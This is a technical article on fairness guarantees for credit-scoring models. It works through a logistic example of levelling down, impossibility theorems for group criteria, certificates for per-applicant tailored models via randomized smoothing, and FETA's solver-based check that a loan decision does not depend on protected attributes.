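The lender could estimate the missing labels, but it would need information beyond the model's own yes-or-no predictions. If it used those predictions as labels, it would count every approved applicant as a repayer and every refused one as a defaulter. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, so equalized odds would appear to hold whatever the decisions were. The extra information could come from a second model trained on whether randomly approved applicants repaid. If that model is less accurate for one group, its errors will distort the fairness objective.

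A less demanding estimate concerns the group as a whole. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates each group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive outcome, from unlabelled data. The simplest way to do this uses the identity

$$\text{approval rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For the lender's group 0 these rates were 75% and 50%. If the same model later approves 60% of new applicants in that group, the implied base rate is 40%, down from 80%. The method assumes that repayers and defaulters in each group still resemble the earlier ones and that only their proportions have changed. In that case, equalized odds needs no correction, while predictive parity can drift and is much harder to restore without labels. But even an exact base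 rate of 40% doesn't tell the lender whether this applicant is among the 40%.

### One step on a logistic model

The squared gap between counterparts needs none of these repairs, and a small model is enough to show what minimising it does. Suppose the lender's score is $ws + vn + b$, where $n$ is a single summary of the applicant's finances. After training, $w = 0.8$ and $b = -0.4$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the score into an approval probability, and the lender approves anyone at or above 0.5. An applicant with $n=0$ has a score of $0.8s - 0.4$, so the two probabilities are

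$$p_1 = \sigma(0.4) = 0.599, \qquad p_0 = \sigma(-0.4) = 0.401$$

The gap is 0.197, and the lender approves the applicant only if $s=1$. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.240 at both points. The gradient of the squared gap with respect to $w$ is therefore

$$2(p_1-p_0)\,p_1(1-p_1) = 2 \times 0.19738 \times 0.24026 = 0.0948$$

With respect to $b$ the gradient is zero, because a small change in $b$ moves both probabilities equally. It is also zero for $v$, since $n=0$. One step of size 5 lowers $w$ from 0.8 to 0.326 and changes nothing else. The scores become −0.074 and −0.4, which gives

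$$p_1 = 0.481, \qquad p_0 = 0.401$$

The gap has fallen to about 0.080, and the lender now refuses the applicant whichever value $s$ has.

### Who gains and who loses

No real person gains from this step. An applicant with $s=0$ had a probability of 0.401, below the threshold, and remains below it. An applicant with $s=1$ loses the loan so that they are treated the same as a hypothetical counterpart.

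In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for this kind of result, where a method achieves equality partly by making the better-off group worse off, without that loss benefiting anyone else. They argue that developers can rarely justify levelling down, and that it results from measuring fairness only by the size of a disparity. The squared gap measures only that size, so it doesn't distinguish a fall in the higher probability from an equal rise in the lower one.

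In this example the result depends on which group the developer labels 1, which few people would regard as an ethical choice. The weight $w$ affects a score only where $s$ is not zero, so the step changes only the scores of the group labelled 1. The developer could equally have reversed the labels or used +½ and −½, with $w$ and $b$ changed to give the same predictions before the step. The same step of size 5 would then produce different decisions.

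| Label of favoured group / other group | Favoured applicant | Other applicant | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.481 | 0.401 | Both refused |
| +½ / −½ | 0.541 | 0.459 | Favoured approved, other refused |
| 0 / 1 | 0.599 | 0.519 | Both approved |

The remaining gap is about 0.08 in every row. In a large network, it would be harder to tell which prediction the parameters move more easily, but the objective would still not depend on which one that is.

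The lender can make the choice explicit by setting a common target for both probabilities. If the target is the higher one, 0.599, the applicant gets the loan whatever the value of $s$. If 0.401 was accurate, the lender bears the cost, as does a borrower who cannot repay the loan. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) uses an average of the two predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. Under its assumptions, this is the most accurate prediction that treats counterparts equally. If the favoured group makes up 80% of the population, the average is 0.559 and the lender approves both counterparts. If it makes up 20%, the average is 0.441 and the lender refuses both.

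Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group must reach instead of requiring equality. Checking a floor on approval rates requires a batch or a count, but no outcomes. A version for a single query could be a rule that the adjustment may never lower the applicant's probability. That would prevent levelling down, but it would also preserve any undeserved advantage already in the higher prediction. Without outcomes, the lender cannot tell whether 0.599 was too high or 0.401 too low.

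### The constant prediction

Giving everybody the same prediction reduces the gap between counterparts to zero. Mohammadi and colleagues mention this as a naive way to guarantee equality and note that it performs poorly. Dwork and colleagues likewise observe that a constant rule always satisfies metric-based fairness, so a loss function is needed to choose among fair rules.

The logistic model can become nearly constant without depending any less on $s$. If $w$ stays at 0.8 and $b$ falls to −5, the approval probabilities are 0.015 for $s=1$ and 0.007 for $s=0$, a gap of only 0.008. The odds of approval are still 2.2 times as high for $s=1$ as for $s=0$, but the lender now refuses almost everybody. Raising $b$ far enough would also shrink the gap, by approving almost everybody.

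One partial remedy is to compare logits, as Garg and colleagues do. In this model the logit gap is $w$, so changing $b$ does not affect it and gradient descent has to reduce the weight on $s$. A more flexible model could still reach a gap of zero by giving everybody the same logit.

Another remedy penalises departures from the original predictions. Petersen and colleagues treat post-processing as a smoothing problem on a graph that links similar people, with a penalty for differences between linked people's outputs. Applied to just two counterparts, with a squared penalty for moving away from the original outputs, this amounts to minimising

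$$(q_1 - 0.599)^2 + (q_0 - 0.401)^2 + \mu\,(q_1-q_0)^2$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the new probabilities. The solution keeps their average at 0.5 and divides the gap by $1+2\mu$. With $\mu=1$ the gap is 0.066, and as $\mu$ grows both probabilities approach 0.5. The system can no longer refuse everybody, but it can be only as accurate as the original model allows.

Tying the objective to accuracy requires outcomes, which are available only in training. In meta-tailoring, the task loss in the outer loop would penalise a constant prediction. The developer would still have to set a maximum for the gap that remains after adaptation and reject any model that exceeds it.

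### Group criteria that exclude one another

A lender that can obtain batches and outcomes might want to add several group criteria to one objective, but when base rates differ, some combinations can be satisfied only in special cases. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the positive outcome, and equal average scores across groups for those who don't.

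The main step is short. Let $\mu_1$ be the average score of repayers in a group and $\mu_0$ that of defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate $p$, so

$$p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0 = p, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \mu_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\mu_1)$$

In the lender's example, the base rates are 80% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. If repayers in both groups average 0.9, defaulters must average 0.40 in group 0 and 0.07 in group 1. The groups can have the same average for repayers and the same average for defaulters only if repayers average $\mu_1 = 1$ and defaulters average $\mu_0 = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

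Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar relation for yes-or-no classifications. It links the false-positive rate to the base rate $p$, the false-negative rate FNR and the positive predictive value PPV, the share of positive classifications that are correct:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The result helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the score satisfied predictive parity. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 60% and FNR 40% for both groups, the formula would give false-positive rates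 of 42% and 26%. Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers, and they disagreed about which criterion should matter.

There is an exception when PPV is 100%. In the earlier example, the lender reached this by refusing both future defaulters and approving one more repayer. Equalized odds then held, and every approved applicant in both groups would repay. But half of the refused applicants in group 0 would have repaid, compared with one in seven in group 1. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that requiring these shares to be equal too would again leave only perfect prediction.

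Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in another way. If groups have equal true-positive and false-positive rates but different base rates, their approval rates can match only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give the example of a bank preselecting mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 younger workers, a tenth of whom would. The bank selects 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, which satisfies both criteria but identifies repayers no better than a lottery would. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it doesn't require reliable outcome data, and they recommend checking whether base rates differ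 before enforcing demographic parity.

Adapting the model to each applicant does not avoid these conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem applies however the scores are computed. An adapted predictor still gives each application a score, and the calculation above uses only averages of those scores. Adding a demographic parity penalty to an equalized odds penalty would make matters worse. When base rates differ, the sum of the two penalties reaches zero only if the decisions carry no information about repayment, so the added penalty would push the system towards the constant prediction that the lender was trying to avoid.

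*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying fairness criteria that cannot all hold exactly. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which near-perfect fairness on all three conditions still requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are consistent if the disparities allowed are moderate. A lender that combines group criteria should therefore state how large a disparity it accepts on each, and check on past data that some useful model meets all the limits.

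Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria, however long, still violates another, even if the groups have equal base rates. Their standard is demanding because it counts every detectable difference between the groups, including those irrelevant to the decision. A lender must justify the criteria it chooses, but it need not satisfy every conceivable one.

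The two criteria that can be computed from a single query are easier to combine with each other, because equality between counterparts is a special case of metric-based fairness in which the metric puts counterparts at distance zero. Neither can replace a group criterion. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can treat all counterparts identically and still violate equalized odds, because it may be accurate only in the contexts where one group appears. A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds on real cases while treating their counterparts differently.

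## What a guarantee must cover when each person gets a different model

When a lender adapts its model to each applicant, every score comes from slightly different parameters, so there is no single model to audit. A fairness guarantee therefore has to cover the adapted predictor, meaning the whole rule that takes an application, adjusts the parameters and returns a score. Alet and colleagues proved several theorems about such predictors, but the theorems concern accuracy and what the adjustment can achieve, and none bounds a fairness violation.

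### What the tailoring theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns meta-tailoring, in which the model trains to predict well after the adjustment. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples, and let $\theta_{x,S}$ be the parameters that the system reaches at input $x$ after training on $S$. The theorem assumes that the procedure is uniformly $\zeta$-stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the task loss at any input by at most $\zeta/n$. If the loss never exceeds $c$, then for any $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

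$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{task}}(f_{\theta_{x,S}}(x),y)\big] \le \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{cont}}(x,\theta_{x,S})\big] + (1-\kappa)\,J$$

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\theta_{x_i,S}}(x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{\zeta}{n} + (2\zeta+c)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$L_{\text{cont}}$ is a contrastive loss, which is small when altered copies of one input have similar internal representations and different inputs have dissimilar ones. $J$ is the average training loss after adjustment, plus an allowance that shrinks as the training set grows. If a lender has 10,000 past loans, $c$ and $\zeta$ are both 1, and $\delta$ is 0.05, the allowance is 0.037. With $\kappa=0$, the lender can then be 95% confident that the expected loss on new applicants is at most 0.037 above the average training loss.

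The theorem takes $\zeta$ as given, so the lender would have to establish it for its own network. The theorem also doesn't apply to tailoring a finished model. Alet and colleagues explain that the proof needs the same computation in training and in use, which only meta-tailoring provides.

Remark 1 extends the result to other label-free objectives by replacing the contrastive loss with $\varphi(L_{\text{tailor}})$, where $\varphi$ is any function that keeps this quantity at least as large as the task loss on average. This helps little with fairness, because a model that refuses everybody has a gap of zero between counterparts, so $\varphi(0)$ must be at least as large as that model's task loss. Even if the fairness objective falls to zero, the bound may therefore be no better than it is for that model. The lender can still set $\kappa=0$, but this removes the fairness objective from the bound.

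Theorem 2 concerns CNGrad, which adjusts only the scales and shifts of the hidden units. Suppose the objective depends on the model's outputs at $k$ versions of the input, such as an application and its counterpart. Alet and colleagues show that, with the earlier layers held fixed, these $k$ outputs are a linear function of the last layer's scales and shifts. For almost every setting of the other weights, that function can produce any $k$ outputs, so the scales and shifts are enough to minimise the objective. By Corollary 1, a tiny random change to the weights avoids the exceptional settings with probability one.

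The theorem assumes a fully connected network with one output, at least $k$ units in each hidden layer and a smooth, increasing activation function. The versions of the input must also be distinct enough that the squared length of each exceeds its inner product with every other version. Two counterparts fail this test if the lender codes the protected attribute as 0 and 1, because the squared length of the version with 0 equals its inner product with the other. They pass if the codes are −½ and +½.

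The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find the right values. The freedom to produce any outputs also has a drawback for fairness, because an adapted model can bring the gap between two counterparts to zero by giving both 0.3 or both 0.7. The theorem doesn't determine which value the system reaches, or whether it reaches the same one when the counterpart applies.

### The gap inside a model and the gap between models

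Write the adapted predictor as

$$F(x) = f_{\theta_x}(x)$$

$F$ can behave quite differently from the models it is made of. In a small experiment, Alet and colleagues tailored a classifier with a straight decision boundary, and the resulting boundary was curved because each point had its own parameters. Similarly, each of a lender's models might give a higher score to a higher income, while $F$ gives a lower score to somebody who earns more.

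The following inequality and the example after it are short derivations made here, not published results. For two people $x$ and $x'$, add and subtract the score that $x'$ would get from the model adapted to $x$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|F(x)-F(x')| \le \underbrace{|f_{\theta_x}(x)-f_{\theta_x}(x')|}_{\text{within-model gap}} + \underbrace{|f_{\theta_x}(x')-f_{\theta_{x'}}(x')|}_{\text{between-model gap}}$$

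The within-model gap compares two people under one set of parameters, and a fairness objective computed at the query can reduce it. The between-model gap is the change in one person's score when parameters adapted to someone else are replaced with their own. An objective computed only at $x$ doesn't include $\theta_{x'}$, the parameters adapted to a second person $x'$, so minimising it doesn't limit this gap.

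The between-model gap can account for all of the unfairness. Take two applicants with identical finances and different values of the protected attribute $s$. The lender's model is $f = b + ws$ with $b=0.3$ and $w=0.4$, so the scores are 0.3 for $s=0$ and 0.7 for $s=1$. The lender wants to close the gap without drifting towards a meaningless constant. For each applicant, it therefore minimises the squared gap plus a penalty for leaving that applicant's own original score:

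$$w^2 + (b+w-0.7)^2 \;\text{ for } s=1, \qquad\quad w^2 + (b-0.3)^2 \;\text{ for } s=0$$

Both objectives can reach zero. The solution for the applicant with $s=1$ is $w=0$ and $b=0.7$, which gives everybody 0.7, and the solution for the applicant with $s=0$ is $w=0$ and $b=0.3$, which gives everybody 0.3. Each adapted model treats the two applicants equally, but the applicants still receive 0.7 and 0.3 from their own models, as they did before the adjustment.

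Gradient descent arrives at this result gradually. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Within-model gap, model for $s=1$ | Within-model gap, model for $s=0$ | Actual difference between the applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.043 | 0.319 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.397 |

The first few steps help because both applicants start from the same parameters and the penalties have had little effect yet. After that, the gaps within each model keep shrinking, but the actual difference between the applicants' scores grows again. A lender that logged only the fairness objective would see steady progress and could report near-perfect compliance after fifty steps. To find the problem, it would have to repeat the whole procedure for the counterpart, including the adjustment, and compare the two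 final scores.

The penalty causes the problem here, because the squared gap alone is the same function for both applicants and would give them the same steps and the same parameters. But a penalty like this is a natural response to the constant prediction, and in a real application other parts of the procedure can just as easily depend on $s$.

### Two repairs

One repair is to make the whole adjustment depend only on non-protected features. Counterparts then get the same parameters, and the between-model gap between them is zero. In the example, the lender can penalise departures from both original scores at once, whoever is applying, as in the smoothing method of Petersen and colleagues:

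$$w^2 + (b+w-0.7)^2 + (b-0.3)^2$$

The solution gives 0.567 for $s=1$ and 0.433 for $s=0$. The gap of 0.133 is the true difference between the two applicants, whereas the flawed objective gave a gap of zero.

No part of the adjustment can depend on the protected attribute $s$. A rule that stops the steps once the applicant's own score crosses the approval threshold would depend on $s$ through that score, and a search for neighbours could use $s$ directly. If the objective involves random noise, counterparts need the same random numbers. The system must also discard its updates after each applicant. Even if the lender meets all these requirements, the repair covers only people whose non-protected features are identical. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds may still get different parameters.

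For those applicants, the lender can try to bound the between-model gap. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance $r$ changes any prediction by at most $Cr$, and that the gradients of the objective at two applicants differ by at most $K\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the fair metric. After one step of size $\lambda$ from the same starting point, the parameters are at most $\lambda K\,d(x,x')$ apart, so

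$$\text{between-model gap} \le \lambda\, C K\, d(x,x')$$

With more steps the two sets of parameters can drift further apart, because each step starts from where the last one ended. If the gradient changes by at most $B$ times the distance between two sets of parameters, the bound after $m$ steps is

$$\text{between-model gap} \le \frac{CK}{B}\big((1+\lambda B)^m-1\big)\, d(x,x')$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$, $C=1$, $K=0.5$ and $B=1$. One step uses up 5% of the difference that the metric allows between two people, leaving 95% for the within-model gap. Ten steps could use up 80%, leaving 20%. More steps usually reduce the within-model gap but loosen the bound on the between-model gap, so the lender would have to choose a number of steps that keeps the sum of the within-model gap and this bound within what the metric allows.

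Alet and colleagues use a constant like $C$ in a related argument, where similar parameters imply similar losses, but they compare two training sets instead of two applicants. The two repairs are related because, if the metric puts counterparts at distance zero, the condition on $K$ requires their gradients to be equal, which keeps their parameters equal too.

For large networks, the difficulty is finding the constants. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that bounds on how fast a whole network's output can change with its input tend to be very loose, and that computing a sharp local bound is intractable in general. $C$, $K$ and $B$ raise similar problems, but involve changes in the parameters as well as the input.

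### Certifying the adapted predictor as a whole

Randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, avoids these constants. It was designed to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, and it treats the classifier as a black box. The system adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\{F(x+\varepsilon)=c\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

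If the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer at every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For two classes this is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, agreement among 90% of the noisy copies certifies a radius of 0.64, and agreement among 99% certifies 1.16.

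The proof uses the worst case among classifiers that agree with the observed 90%, which is the one that changes its answer soonest as the input moves in a given direction. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For 90% of the noise to fall on one side, the boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the input, which is 0.64 when $\sigma=0.5$. Any smaller movement leaves the majority on the same side.

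The theorem allows the classifier being smoothed to be any function, even a random one. That classifier can therefore be the complete adapted predictor, including the gradient steps, and the guarantee needs no separate bound on the gap between models. The certificate applies to the smoothed rule $g$, so the lender would have to use $g$.

To certify $F$, the system must add the noise first and then tailor the model separately to each noisy copy. If a lender instead tailors the model once, at the original application, and then smooths the result, the certificate covers only that adapted model and limits only the within-model gap. The next applicant would get different parameters, to which the certificate doesn't apply. Alet and colleagues tailored to each noisy copy by building the tailoring into the network's ordinary computation. Each copy got a single tailoring step, using a label-free objective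 that encouraged similar internal features at the input and at a slightly noisier version of it. Certifying one image took 100,000 predictions.

The table compares ordinary smoothing with the meta-tailored version on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An image counts as zero in the average certified radius if the prediction is wrong.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Average certified radius, ordinary | Average certified radius, meta-tailored | Increase | Correct predictions, ordinary / meta-tailored | Correct and certified to radius 0.5, ordinary / meta-tailored |
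|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.494 | 5.1% | 67% / 72% | 49% / 55% |
| 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.819 | 13.8% | 57% / 66% | 46% / 54% |
| 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.032 | 19.6% | 44% / 52% | 38% / 45% |

These results show that a model can adapt to each input and still have a certificate, without losing accuracy. They don't show how much of the gain comes from adjusting to each image. The meta-tailored networks started from Cohen and colleagues' weights and were then trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). In the planetary experiment, most of the benefit of meta-tailoring appeared before any adjustment at the query, and the same may be true here.

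Other improvements to smoothing did about as well as meta-tailoring. Two training methods that Alet and colleagues list for comparison reached 0.528 and 0.544 at the lowest noise level, both higher than meta-tailoring, which had the best average only at the highest noise level. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, both methods did much better than meta-tailoring at every noise level.

The average radius is itself a doubtful measure. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius if the tester takes enough samples. They also show that the average strongly favours easy inputs. With $\sigma=1$, raising the agreement on one image from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as raising it from zero to 76% on another. Training methods that improved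 the average had reduced performance on hard images, and the researchers warn that a face recognition system could score well while consistently failing on some faces. The ImageNet gains are less open to this criticism than most, because the share of images both correct and certified rose at every radius where the ordinary method's share was above zero. But even a well-constructed average doesn't show whether a certificate covers an individual applicant's case.

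### Why a ball around an image is not a fairness certificate

A certified radius defines a ball containing every input within that distance of the original. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, the full range of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by just 10 moves it about 15. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 3.8 at the highest noise level in the table. The ball therefore contains mostly pictures that look identical to a human observer, and fairness between those is not in question. A picture of the same person with a different skin tone would usually lie far outside it.

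*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) certifies a more suitable set of inputs. It uses a generative model that converts a photograph into a list of numbers and back without loss. In these numbers, a gradual change in an attribute such as skin tone is a straight line, whereas in pixels it is a complicated curve that no ball captures well. One smoothing step proves that everybody on the line gets nearly the same internal representation. A second proves that the classifier's output is constant over a region large enough to contain all of those representations. Together they certify, with high probability, that people who differ only in the attribute get the same classification. Peychev and colleagues report that the method increased certified individual fairness by up to 90%. The certificate is meaningful only if the pictures generated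 along the line really show the same person with another skin tone, so somebody has to check them.

If a lender codes the protected attribute in a loan application as 0 or 1, changing it moves the application a distance of 1. A certified radius above 1 therefore covers the counterpart, and with $\sigma=0.5$ this requires at least 97.7% of the noisy copies to agree. But this distance gives equal weight to one unit of every feature, whether the unit is a pound of income or a missed payment. The radius also varies from person to person, while individual fairness sets one rule for every pair.

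Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, address both problems by matching the noise to the metric. They consider metrics that give each feature a weight, and draw noise $t$ with a density proportional to $e^{-2d(0,t)}$. Moving from one applicant to another at distance $d$ then changes the density of any noisy copy by a factor of at most $e^{2d}$, so the two applicants' probabilities of any outcome differ by at most $d$. For applicants 0.1 apart, the factor is at most about 1.22 and the approval probabilities differ by less than 0.1. This holds for every pair of applicants and any underlying model, so a lender could use a tailored model as the underlying model. Yeom and Fredrikson prove a similar result for Gaussian noise when there are two possible outcomes.

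In practice the lender can only estimate the probabilities from samples. With 100,000 samples, the estimates for two given applicants differ by at most $d+0.01$, except with a probability of about 0.0002. The guarantee covers only the probabilities, so it no longer holds if the lender turns them into decisions with a hard cut-off.

Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothing on four datasets, including records of income and reoffending. With Gaussian noise, the networks roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method. For detecting epileptic seizures, the original network was 96.6% accurate, and the smoothed network stayed within 0.2% of that under two of the three metrics, while logistic regression reached 82.2%. However, these accuracy figures come from choosing the more likely class, which is the step that loses the guarantee. The metric's weights also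 came from a logistic regression on the same data, so a feature counted as important for fairness if it had helped predict past outcomes. If those outcomes reflect discrimination, the metric may reflect it too.

### Adapting the noise as well

Large noise harms accuracy near a decision boundary and small noise limits the certificate far from one, so several researchers have tried to choose the noise level separately for each input. This brings back the between-model gap in another form. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that the usual certificates are then unjustified, because the formula for $R$ assumes that a neighbouring input gets the same noise level, when it would actually get its own.

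They also calculated how little the noise may vary. For a CIFAR-10 image with 99.9% agreement, no certificate can cover a neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the image's. For ImageNet's larger images, the figure is 99.4%. A loan application has far fewer features than an image has pixels, so the limits would be looser, but a lender would still have to check them. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) repeats the warning that both inputs need the same noise distribution.

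One remedy, used in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), is to store the regions already certified and prevent a new certified region from overlapping an old one that has a different prediction. This makes the certificates sound, but it would be awkward in lending. The decision on an applicant could depend on whether someone similar had applied earlier, and the lender would have to keep every application.

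Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify several adaptive steps together. Each step receives only a noisy version of the input, but may use the results of all the earlier steps to decide what to do. The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy computation can reveal about its input. If the steps use noise levels $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, the certified radius is the same as for a single step with

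$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2+\dots+1/\sigma_k^2}}$$

Two steps with noise level 1 are equivalent to one step with noise level 0.71. Averaging two independent noisy copies also leaves a noise level of 0.71, so adaptation itself does not reduce the certified radius. In the image classifier, the first step finds the important parts of a picture and the second classifies the picture with the rest masked. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was up to 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory to a longer chain of steps that gradually remove noise from an image. A tailoring procedure could follow this pattern if every gradient step worked from a noisy copy of the application. The certified region would still be a ball, and the lender would have to reshape it to fit a fair metric.

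### Five conditions for a guarantee

Individual fairness requires a proof that $|F(x)-F(x')|$ is at most $d(x,x')$ plus a stated tolerance, for every pair in a stated set of people. A group criterion would instead require a proof about rates over a batch or a sequence, but the lender would still have to meet the same five conditions.

1. The lender can evaluate the criterion with the information it has when it decides. If the criterion needs an estimated outcome or an estimated metric, the guarantee holds only as far as the estimate does.

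2. The system checks the result of the adjustment against the tolerance, and has a fallback if the check fails. Gradient descent may stop short of the minimum, so the number of steps proves nothing. The fallback must satisfy the criterion too. If one applicant passes the check and their counterpart goes to a human reviewer, the two may still get different decisions.

3. The comparison between people uses each person's own adapted model. For counterparts, the lender can share one adjustment between them, or run the full procedure for both and combine the answers, for example by a majority vote. For people who are merely similar, it needs a bound on the between-model gap or a certificate for the whole of $F$.

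4. The guarantee covers every input in the stated set, including unusual ones. Testing gives something weaker. If a lender tests 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar applicants would suffer one, but it can't say which. Certificates based on sampling also fail occasionally. At the customary error rate of 0.1% for each certificate, as many as ten in 10,000 could be expected to be invalid.

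5. The adapted predictor remains accurate, and for each group separately. Refusing everybody would satisfy the other four conditions. Smoothing can also harm some classes more than others, because strong noise shrinks the regions of input space that belong to compact classes, as Súkeník and colleagues recount. Theorem 1 is useful here, since it bounds the expected loss of a meta-tailored model after adjustment. But it bounds an average over everybody, and a small group could fare much worse without affecting that average noticeably.

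## Giving the same decision to people who differ only in a protected attribute

In 2019 a couple who shared all their bank accounts and assets received different credit limits on Apple's credit card. Mohammadi and colleagues cite this as a case that FETA, their system for correcting decisions at prediction time, should prevent. FETA leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it isn't a form of tailoring, but it also acts on each query, and it has a proof that covers every possible applicant.

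Its criterion is the equality between counterparts described earlier, applied to decisions instead of probabilities. Let $g(n,s)$ be the model's yes-or-no decision for a person with protected attributes $s$ and other features $n$. The model is free of what Mohammadi and colleagues, following earlier work on software testing, call causal discrimination if

$$g(n,s)=g(n,s') \quad \text{for every } n \text{ and every pair } s,s'$$

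"Every $n$" includes combinations of income, debts and history that no applicant has had yet, so tests on past data can't establish the property.

### Searching for a counterpart with the opposite decision

FETA first checks whether any counterpart of the applicant would get the opposite decision. It works on ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\hat z=\max(0,z)$. Mohammadi and colleagues rewrite the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve these programs exactly, apart from rounding errors.

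The weighted sums are already linear, but the bend at zero is not. The encoding therefore gives each unit a switch $\delta$, which is 0 or 1, and uses bounds $l \le z \le u$ that the system works out in advance:

$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le u\,\delta, \qquad \hat z \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

If $\delta=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $\hat z = z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. If $\delta=0$, the first and third force $\hat z = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit's output exactly. The networks in the experiments have three hidden layers of 16 units, so they have 48 switches.

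With two more constraints, the encoding can be used to search for values of the protected attributes that would reverse the decision. One fixes the non-protected inputs at the applicant's values, and the other requires an output on the opposite side of the decision threshold. The solver either finds such values or proves that none exist.

Checking that a network's decision doesn't depend on a protected attribute is much easier for one applicant than for all applicants at once. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, attempt the check for all applicants by joining two copies of a network that receive the same non-protected features and different protected ones. Their tool, PyFair, searches for any input on which the copies disagree. It found violations even in networks that other researchers had already treated for bias. If the search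 finishes, it can also certify that no violation exists, but the number of cases and the solver's running time often prevent it from finishing.

### A vote among the counterparts

Finding a conflict doesn't settle which decision is right. FETA takes a vote among all versions of the applicant, including the real one, and gives each version equal weight:

$$h(n) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \sum_{s}\big(2g(n,s)-1\big) \ge 0, \qquad \text{otherwise } h(n)=0$$

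Each version adds 1 to the sum if its decision is 1 and subtracts 1 if its decision is 0. The solver searches for a version whose decision conflicts with the applicant's original decision, excludes it, and searches again. It can stop once the conflicting versions it has found make up half of all versions, even if there are more.

The decision is provably fair because the sum includes the same versions of the applicant no matter which one applies, so they all get the same result. The proof doesn't depend on the training data or on how common the applicant's features are.

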